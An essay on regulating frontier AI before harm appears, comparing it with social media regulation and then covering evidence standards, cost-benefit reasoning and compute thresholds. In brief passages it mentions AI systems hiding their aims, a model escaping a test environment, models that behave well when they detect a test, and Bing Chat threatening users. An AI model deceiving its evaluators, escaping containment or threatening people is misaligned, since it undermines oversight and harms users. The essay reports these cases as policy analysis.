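# Regulating AI before harm appears: compute thresholds, capability tests and early warning signs as evidence

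## What social media regulators had to go on

Frontier AI regulation covers the laws, official tests and company commitments that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The worst harms its supporters fear, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help, have not happened. Legislators who want to act beforehand therefore need something else to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model or its results on tests of dangerous skills. Critics reply that such measurements are noisy, easy to game or only loosely tied to real damage. Social media is a useful comparison because its regulators spent years arguing mostly about damage that, if real, had already happened.

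### Why the harm was hard to establish

Adolescent mental health got worse in many Western countries during the 2010s, as smartphones made social media available at all hours. Whether one caused the other is disputed. Researchers would normally compare people who use a product with people who don't, but almost nobody was left who didn't use social media. *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), a review by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, cites survey data in which 95% of American teenagers had a smartphone. It also points out that few studies could observe teenagers before their first exposure, which made it hard to establish whether social media use came before any change in their mental health.

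Experiments avoid part of this problem. Researchers ask a random group of users to quit for a while, then compare their mood with that of users who carried on. But Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that these trials don't measure the effect in dispute. The worry is about a whole generation joining young and staying on, whereas a trial participant has probably used the apps for years, quits for one to three weeks, and still goes to a school where nearly everybody else is online. If the harm comes partly from what mass adoption did to teenage social life, these trials will miss that part, so a small effect in a trial is weak evidence against a large overall effect.

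There is some evidence that peers affect how much students value social media. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, cite a study in which Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for a month. The students asked for an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the researchers added that most other students on campus would quit too, the average price fell below zero, meaning that students would have paid to make it happen.

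Depression, the main outcome studied, has many causes, and some of them also change how much a teenager uses a phone. The National Academies committee gave the example of a teenager who learns that her parents are divorcing and turns to social media for distraction. The psychological effects of the divorce may take months to show, so a survey would record heavy use first and illness afterwards, wrongly suggesting that social media caused the illness.

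Social media companies held the best records of what teenagers did online. Outside researchers mostly relied on teenagers' estimates of their own hours, which were inaccurate, and could rarely see what had been on the screen. The Los Angeles Times' *Science doesn’t yet support broad restrictions on teens’ access to social media* reported that the committee accepted some of the companies' reasons for withholding data, since the records could be used for surveillance or blackmail, but still wanted Congress to make them share it with researchers. The article also describes a problem that such a law would not solve. By the time a study that follows teenagers for several years ends, they may have moved to an app that did not exist when it began.

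A careful study of social media and teenagers' emotional difficulties came out only in December 2025, the month Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s took effect. Researchers at the University of Manchester surveyed 25,600 British pupils once a year from 2021 to 2023. They found no increase in pupils' emotional difficulties a year after those pupils had used social media more than was usual for them. However, a yearly survey cannot pick up difficulties that start in spring and end by autumn, as Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* noted.

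### The dispute over the findings

In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, both then at Oxford, published an analysis of surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Large surveys contain hundreds of questions, and they suspected that researchers could combine these in many defensible ways and then publish the combination that gave a striking result. To address this, they mapped out the defensible analyses, ran them all and reported the full range of results, an approach Orben describes in her thesis chapter *Improving Transparency*. They found a very small negative association between technology use and well-being, which explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. The share explained is the square of the correlation, so the correlation was about 0.06 in size, where 1 would be a perfect match. They thought this was probably too small to warrant a change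 of policy. The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement said that someone who knew only how long a teenager spends on devices could predict that teenager's well-being only poorly.

The figure covers all digital technology, including television and computer games, so it is not an estimate for Instagram. One expert told the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, that the study could measure only how long teenagers used technology, and that what they did with it and at what time of day might matter more.

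Haidt and Rausch quote a far more alarming number from one of the same sources, the Millennium Cohort Study of British children. Among 10,904 fourteen-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. Both numbers can be right, though neither shows that social media caused the depression. Suppose that one teenager in five is a heavy user, and that 20% of heavy users are depressed, compared with 10% of everyone else. Heavy users then have double the risk, but heavy use explains only about 1.5% of the variation in who is depressed, because most heavy users are not depressed and many depressed teenagers are light users. The 0.4% figure is plausibly lower still because it averages over more technologies and vaguer outcomes.

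Researchers had the same kind of dispute over the trials. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 experiments on cutting down social media and found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Haidt and Rausch object that he mixed very different experiments. They prefer an analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants, in which depression fell by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. Most researchers would call even those effects modest. Felton's objection still applies, because these are effects on people who quit more or less alone.

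Official bodies did not agree either. In a May 2023 report, the US Surgeon General called for policies that would further limit children's access to social media. In December, the National Academies committee concluded that the literature did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health at the population level, though it accepted that some features harm some young people. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared these two reports with advisories from the American Psychological Association and found that less than 1% of the sources overlapped, although the types of research were broadly similar.

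That comparison is a chapter of the 2026 *World Happiness Report*, where it follows the chapter by Haidt and Rausch. In it, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski examine how official bodies turn research into advice, and do not test for harm themselves. Readers still have some reason to treat the two chapters as opposed, since Haidt and Rausch conclude that social media is harming adolescents on a scale large enough to cause changes across whole populations, while Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski call the causal evidence limited and warn against premature certainty.

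Much of the disagreement is about who should carry the burden of proof, which another survey of the usual kind would not settle. Haidt and Rausch ask for the standard of a civil trial, under which a claim need only be more likely true than not. They think a false alarm would do little harm, because children would only have to wait until 16 for an account. The National Academies committee put more weight on what teenagers would lose, particularly marginalised ones who find company online. On that view, an earlier rule could itself have done harm.

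By late November 2026, Australia, Indonesia and Malaysia had begun limiting social media use by under-16s, according to the Korean daily Segye Ilbo's *호주서 시작된 청소년 SNS 규제… 세계 각국으로 확산*, and Andorra had just passed a law to do so, according to Biometric Update's *Andorra sets 16 years as minimum age* (2026). In the United States, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March and awarded one young user $6 million in damages, a verdict Meta has appealed, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta settled with nearly every state in August for up to $18 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

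The jury had to decide whether two companies had been careless towards one user. It could do that without settling the researchers' broader question of how social media had affected a generation.

### What the platforms measured

Social media companies were taking measurements all along, so regulators may have had a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before the damage occurs.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a Facebook whistleblower, released thousands of internal documents. They included a six-country study in which a third of teenage girls reported that using Instagram worsened their problems with body image, and 22% reported an improvement. Arturo Béjar, another whistleblower, had led a survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users, in which 13% of those aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances within the past week. Snap staff knew in 2022 that users were submitting about 10,000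 reports a month of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images).

In 2020, Meta ran a randomised trial with the media measurement company Nielsen in which it asked some users to deactivate Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to internal documents disclosed in a lawsuit in 2025, Meta then called off further work and dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company.

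Haidt and Rausch assembled these examples from leaks and court filings, and they say they are making the case for the prosecution. Meta disputes the allegations in the filings and, according to Platformer, told Reuters that the documents rely on "cherry-picked quotes". The selection is surely one-sided, but the existence of the research is harder to dismiss.

But most of this evidence came too late to serve as a warning. Unwanted advances and sextortion were already harming people by the time anyone counted them. The deactivation trial was closer to an early warning, since a change in mood over a week might predict later illness, but Meta ran it about sixteen years after Facebook opened, on people who were already users.

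There was a better opportunity at the beginning, when Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. This briefly created the comparison group that researchers later lacked. Haidt and Rausch cite an analysis of that period in which symptoms of mental illness rose soon after the site reached a campus. A regulator who had that result in 2006 would have had several years' notice before adolescent social life moved onto the platforms in most Western countries, in the early or mid 2010s. However, the evidence concerned college students and an early version of a single site.

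Regulators also had no agreed measure to ask for before a product's release. In 2023, the National Academies committee was still recommending that the International Organization for Standardization convene a group to write standards for platform design, transparency and data use. In its chapter on research, the committee also asked research funders to stress the need for validated tools to measure exposure. It did not explicitly say that no pre-release test existed, but its call for standards suggests that none had been agreed.

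The result of a test would have depended heavily on how long it ran. When researchers split Ferguson's experiments by length, people who gave up social media for less than a week felt worse by 0.175 standard deviations, while people who gave it up for longer felt better by 0.156. Haidt and Rausch attribute the early dip to something like withdrawal. If they are right, a law that required a two-day trial would have produced misleading evidence that the product was good for its users.

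So the claim about leading indicators holds in a weaker form. Possible indicators existed, mostly inside the companies, but regulators had none that they could both see and agree on.

### Harm, proxies and triggers

Observed harm is injury or loss that has already occurred and can be attributed to a technology. Sextortion on Snapchat is an example. The rise in teenage depression is a real loss, but researchers disagree about whether it can be attributed to social media.

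A proxy is something measurable that stands in for a harm or risk that nobody can measure directly. Much of the social media research relied on hours of daily use, which is a poor proxy because an evening of chatting with friends counts the same as an evening of watching videos that promote anorexia. A leading indicator is a proxy that people expect to change before the harm occurs. A measurement that changes early is still not useful if it is only weakly related to the harm.

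A trigger is the measured condition that brings a legal duty or restriction into force, and it doesn't have to be a measure of harm. Under Australia's social media ban, the trigger is the user's age, which is at best a rough proxy for vulnerability. Legislators could write an age limit into law without first resolving the dispute over whether social media causes depression.

Frontier AI regulators have three main candidates for the early measurement that social media regulators lacked. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as attacking a computer network. A precursor is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not, as when a model breaks out of a test environment and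 its developer shuts it down before anyone gets hurt.

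## What evidence a rule needs before harm appears

Regulators can track training compute, test results and early warning signs before a disaster, but they still have to decide how strong that evidence must be to justify a rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks builds up slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

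Regulation lags partly because developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and tests before release often fail to predict how it behaves in use. Developers also publish only some of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that came up and the results of internal tests. The best systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. Even with better evidence, a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival.

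Waiting may also use up the time governments need to prepare. The report's first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), made this point about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control. If progress were extremely rapid and systems commonly hid their real aims, too little time might remain for the necessary technical work once the risk became clear. The same passage warns that preparation has drawbacks and that the risk may never materialise.

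California's legislature faced the dilemma in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of large models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes an open letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models.

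Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Casper and colleagues group him with Lofgren, but his reasons were different. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, which might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system would operate in a high-risk setting. He wanted a solution informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities. He did not explain what that would contain, but a trajectory describes where things are heading, so he almost certainly did not mean a count of past victims.

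### Reasons to demand strong evidence

In the month of the veto, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors published the best-known argument for a high standard of evidence, *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024). They wrote that "highly committal policy" should rest on evidence that meets a "high evidentiary standard", because they feared that major laws might do more harm than good if legislators did not clearly understand the risks. This leaves room for lighter measures on weaker evidence. They also proposed milestones, such as research on marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds to that from existing tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues complain that these milestones are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have reached them.

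Bommasani was also a lead writer of a report that Newsom requested that same month, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report kept the emphasis on marginal risk, but it also treated the inconclusive evidence as a reason for policies that would generate more evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of adverse events. The 2024 article had already called for incident reporting and testing, though according to Casper and colleagues it gave regulators no particular role in either.

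Early rules may also fix the wrong problem. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?*, an article from a Washington think tank, responds to the many people who want Congress to regulate AI now because they think it acted too late on social media. It argues that people have never agreed on what a better online world would look like. Some want platforms to remove more controversial posts, while others want them to remove fewer. Even people with the same goal disagree about how to reach it. Congress still hasn't passed a general data privacy law, partly because its members can't agree on whether individuals should be able to sue or whether federal law should override state law. Laws can also do unintended harm, as when a measure against online sex trafficking puts sex workers in danger.

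This is a good argument against writing detailed rules for social media in 2006. It is much weaker against a rule requiring platforms to share data with researchers, which would have required far less agreement about what a better online world looks like. Such a rule might also have preserved records from before almost every teenager had an account, which later researchers badly needed. ITIF does not think waiting is always right, since it says Congress should have passed a privacy law years ago.

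Delay is more attractive to people who expect large benefits from AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risks, such as human extinction. He thinks regulation would slow valuable progress and regulators should wait until they know more. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns, however, that in complex systems the decisive information may arrive only after intervention has become more costly or less effective, so it argues that cost-benefit analysis can sometimes favour acting early.

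Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, object to the estimates of extinction risk on which a precautionary rule could rest. Their paper *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* examines the ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes among similar drivers, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and the estimates of people who spent months on the question can differ a hundredfold.

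A forecaster's good track record is weak evidence about their estimates of rare risks, because ordinary forecasting questions barely penalise exaggerating those risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If they answered separate sets of questions, each would need to make around a trillion forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score, a standard measure based on squared error. If they answered the same questions, a rough calculation gives about 100,000, still more than anyone will answer.

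There is also a political argument for requiring evidence. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a guess that reasonable people can reject is not enough. This matters most when the restriction would be expensive and would fall mainly on certain groups, as a ban on releasing open models would.

The essay is about extinction, so its argument is weaker against estimates of the risk of smaller disasters, such as cyberattacks, which have some precedents. The argument is also hard to use in defense of inaction, because someone who can't estimate the probability of extinction can't be confident that it is low.

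### Prediction as evidence

Bommasani and colleagues would count more than observed harm as evidence, including historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They point out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode.

The nuclear example establishes the principle, but harm from AI is harder to predict. Physicists could predict the damage from a bomb because they had a well-tested theory. AI researchers have no comparable theory, and the California report itself describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature. A prediction about a frontier model is therefore only as reliable as the test or comparison it is based on.

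Some of the evidence Newsom wanted arrived within nine months of the veto. Bommasani and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement of April 2025 that its models were on the verge of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The next month, Anthropic said it had added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These statements indicated where capabilities were heading, though neither reported observed harm. Both companies based them on their own tests, so a regulator with no testing programme would have depended on what the companies chose to publish.

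### Process rules and substantive rules

How much evidence a rule needs depends partly on what the rule does. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that governments should adopt process rules precisely when nobody knows how dangerous the models are. They propose fifteen such measures, including requirements that developers register their models, assess the risks and report incidents.

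Biases in the existing evidence may persist, because researchers tend to study what is easy to measure and companies tend to publish what suits them. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft patched the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the disaster of 1986. A craft that failed on one launch in four would still have about a 7.5% chance of nine successes in a row, so the record by itself was weak evidence of safety.

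Regulators cannot expect outsiders to supply all the evidence a rule needs. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on federal AI policy, found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal citations than other commenters. But those groups can cite only the information they have access to, and developers still keep much of what they know about their own models private.

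Mistakes in process rules also usually do less damage. If a law requires developers to register every model above a compute threshold, and some of those models are harmless, a few companies will do unnecessary paperwork. Casper and colleagues call that risk "practically negligible" compared with the possible harms. They don't estimate the cost, but they note that leading developers have already promised to do the more burdensome items on the list, such as risk assessments. That is less reassuring for a small company that has made no such promise.

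Companies may also fear that the documents they produce will lead to lawsuits or stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. This is a fair answer about regulation, but it doesn't address the fear of lawsuits. Lawyers already advise companies to avoid putting dangers in writing, which Casper and colleagues take as a reason to make documentation compulsory.

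A single bill often contains both kinds of rule. SB 1047 required developers to submit a safety plan, which was a process rule, but it also required them to be able to turn models off, which was closer to a substantive one. Casper and colleagues would only make developers document whether they have a shutdown procedure. Even a duty to test can become a temporary ban if the test delays a release for long enough. Legislators therefore have to consider how burdensome a rule would be, whichever kind it is called.

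### Whether calls for evidence are a delaying tactic

Casper and colleagues also accuse industries facing regulation of often demanding more evidence to delay it. They cite the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these remarks beside a passage from Lofgren's letter, with the subjects blanked out, and ask readers to guess who said what.

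They add that *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* had seventeen authors, five of whom, including a vice president at Meta, had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name those affiliations.

The missing disclosures are a good reason to read the article more carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong. The matching quotations are weaker evidence than they seem, because Casper and colleagues chose disputes in which the danger turned out to be real. A list of false alarms would make the people who asked for more evidence look wise. The cases also differ from AI in that oil and tobacco companies misrepresented evidence they already had, whereas nobody has shown that AI developers are hiding proof of a coming catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues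 discuss the same two industries and conclude that governments need some independent way to check what companies claim, though they say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share those industries' motives.

Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, suggests testing the sincerity of people who want evidence-based rules by asking them to say in advance which findings would justify action, as an if-then rule does. The reason is that, ideally, nobody will ever have real-world evidence of an AI catastrophe. The 2024 article does fairly well on this test, since it asks for a blueprint that matches possible findings to policy responses. It is much harder to defend people who cite the lack of evidence and also oppose every rule that would produce it.

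### A worked example

How much evidence a rule needs depends on its cost. Suppose a dangerous model will cause a loss of L unless something prevents it, and a rule costs C for each model it covers and prevents a share e of the harm from dangerous ones. If p is the probability that a given model is dangerous, the rule prevents an expected loss of p × e × L per model. This exceeds the rule's cost when p is greater than C/(eL).

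This example uses made-up figures to compare a duty to test a model with a ban on releasing it. L is $50 billion.

| Rule | Cost per model (C) | Share of harm prevented (e) | Rule pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing duty | $50 million | 0.3 | 0.33% |
| Ban on release | $5 billion | 0.9 | 11% |

The ban prevents three times as much harm but costs a hundred times as much, so the harm must be about 33 times as probable before the ban is justified.

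Now suppose that 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that regulators have a rough screen that catches 90% of the dangerous models, which is 9, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990, which is 99. Only 9 of the 108 flagged models, or 8.3%, are then dangerous. That share is well above what the testing duty requires but too low to justify the ban. Testing all 108 would cost $5.4 billion and prevent an expected $135 billion in losses, while banning them all would cost $540 billion and prevent an expected $405 billion.

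This screen would be good enough to justify the less burdensome rule, a testing duty, even though more than nine in ten of its flags are false. It would also spare most developers that duty, because only one of the 892 unflagged models is dangerous, and a probability of 0.11% is too low to justify testing.

### Where the calculation fails

Nobody knows how many models in 1,000 are dangerous, but a legislator only needs to know whether p, the probability that a flagged model is dangerous, is high enough to justify the rule. If just one model in 1,000 were dangerous, p would be about 0.9%, still above the 0.33% needed to justify the testing duty. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore weakens the case for the ban more than the case for the duty. But if credible estimates of p fell on both sides of 0.33%, the formula could not settle whether even the testing duty was justified.

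The analysis might also leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes a 2013 argument by Grant and Quiggin about choosing between a well-understood option and one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks alone will underestimate the harm from the second option. This supports precaution about AI only if its surprises are probably mostly bad. Someone who expects unforeseen medical discoveries from AI would count losing them as an overlooked harm of the ban.

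Irreversible losses cause a different problem, because the formula treats every loss as a sum of money that gains elsewhere could offset. A government can repeal a bad rule, though perhaps with difficulty, but it cannot undo an extinction. Under the Rio Declaration, a 1992 international statement on the environment, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* points out that this is not a cost-benefit test. A measure can be the cheapest way to get a certain amount of protection and still cost more than the protection is worth. Giving L an enormous value does not help either, because the probability needed to justify a rule falls towards zero as L grows, until almost any guess about p justifies almost any rule.

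The formula also leaves out the value of information. If the testing duty prevented no harm by itself, e would be zero, and by the formula the duty could never be worth its cost. But suppose that the test, applied to the 108 flagged models, again caught 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. It would flag about 18 models, each with a 45% chance of being dangerous. Banning those 18 would cost $90 billion and prevent about $365 billion in losses, which would easily justify spending $5.4 billion on testing. This result holds only if the test and the screen make their mistakes independently. A dangerous model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could pass any number of tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

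## Training compute as a trigger

Training compute is the easiest measure for regulators to use when screening frontier models. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and laws express the totals as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP means a 1 followed by 25 zeros. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, limits compute because the figure is available before training starts. It says that limiting capabilities would be preferable, but that no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

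### How to estimate training compute

A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, known as parameters. During training it processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes a prediction, and about four more while the training software works out how to adjust it. This gives a simple formula:

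training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens by 6 gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 that several American states use. Meta's Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

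Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware they use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. About 5,300 of these chips would need ten weeks to reach 10^25 operations. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

Outsiders often don't know a model's size or the hardware used to train it. In those cases Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates training compute from benchmark scores. When its researchers tested this method on models whose compute they already knew, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They estimated 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the Llama 3 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have wrongly placed it above the EU threshold of 10^25.

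### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* still gave that figure in its text of July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the classification stands.

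The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. The criteria for doing so still begin with measures of size: the number of parameters, the data and the compute (*Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The Commission chose this figure because training a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data typically takes about that much compute. This is consistent with the formula, by which 10^23 FLOP would train such a model on about 17 trillion tokens. The threshold is only indicative, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech falls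 outside the definition. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and says it chose compute because it combines model size and data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

Developers may estimate training compute from either the hardware or the model's architecture, provided the estimate is accurate to within 30%, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). If a developer underestimated by 30%, a run that used 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP would appear to fall just under the 10^25 threshold. Heim and Koessler don't think such details are critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% underestimate equals about three months of growth.

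Under a separate rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the fallback threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. This can make the rule much stricter when the original developer keeps its figures secret. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and a third of that is 46 times the fallback threshold. Few companies would have reached either threshold in 2024, when Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, usually took about 1% of the original compute.

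In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois have since put the same number into law and added revenue tests. Under California's SB 53, every developer of a model above 10^26 operations has some duties, while the heavier ones apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a $500 million revenue test. In China, an early draft of a national AI law listed training compute among the criteria for "critical AI", according to Heim and Koessler.

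### How many models are above each line

Epoch's list, which runs to about mid-2025, contains 33 models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It includes another 22 that were probably below that threshold, though Epoch could not rule out that they reached it. Epoch has high confidence in only nine of the 33 estimates. Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch marks the Claude Opus 4 figure of 1.5 × 10^26 as speculative.

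The number of models above compute thresholds is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These projections are highly uncertain, and the conservative and aggressive scenarios for 2027 give about 10 and 80 models. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

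If these forecasts are roughly right, the EU threshold will soon cover many models far from the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. At that level, it would have covered only the two models above from Epoch's mid-2025 list, and perhaps a few whose compute Epoch could not estimate. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but provides no automatic formula for doing so.

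### Evidence that compute tracks capability

The main evidence for using compute comes from scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as its training compute rises. Heim and Koessler argue that lower error tends to come with better performance on real tasks, and that more capable models can do more damage if misused or if they pursue the wrong goals. Each step adds uncertainty, and they call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an "even cruder" one for the risk of large-scale harm.

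The leading models of 2023 and 2024 fit the pattern well. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written shortly after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, points out that GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had roughly equal abilities and used similar amounts of compute. Epoch's compute estimates for the largest versions it lists range from 2.1 × 10^25 to 5.0 × 10^25. However, Epoch inferred the Claude figure, and part of the Gemini one, from benchmark scores, so those two are not independent evidence that compute and scores are correlated.

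Epoch could estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores with an average error of a factor of 2.2, which also supports a close link between the two. But Epoch fitted this relationship only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it left out reasoning models, which do extra computing before they answer. The link it found is therefore among models of similar design and date, and may not hold over the years that a legal threshold has to work.

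### Why the link is loosening

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. Published estimates of the improvement range from about 3 times to about 60 times a year. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, an improvement of 3 times a year would let developers reproduce it with 10^25 FLOP in about two years. At 60 times a year, they would need about seven months, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

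A model can also improve a lot after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A fivefold gain would make a model the size of Llama 3 70B perform like one trained with 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while barely changing its official compute total. Heim and Koessler would still exclude this later compute from the total, because it is small, hard to track across repeated rounds of fine-tuning and not part of the scaling laws. The EU includes it. Its approach now looks more sensible, because Heim and Koessler were writing in 2024, before developers spent heavily on this later stage to produce reasoning models.

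Users can add compute after a model's release by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration rather than a measurement, so it should not be taken as typical. Ansari also surveyed the EU Act, the American executive order and Britain's emerging voluntary code, and found that none addressed compute at the time of use.

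Distillation creates a similar gap. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one and gets some of the benefit of the larger model's training without repeating it. Recital 111 of the EU Act counts the computing used to generate synthetic data, but its list of examples doesn't mention the computing used to train the larger model, which may be most of the total.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the most awkward case for compute thresholds. Epoch found that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released six months earlier. Epoch's mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If both estimates are right, one of the best models of its year was below the 10^26 FLOP threshold that American states use to define frontier models. However, Epoch marks the GPT-4.5 figure as low-precision, and an error typical of such estimates could put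 that model above 10^26 FLOP.

### Compute as a first filter

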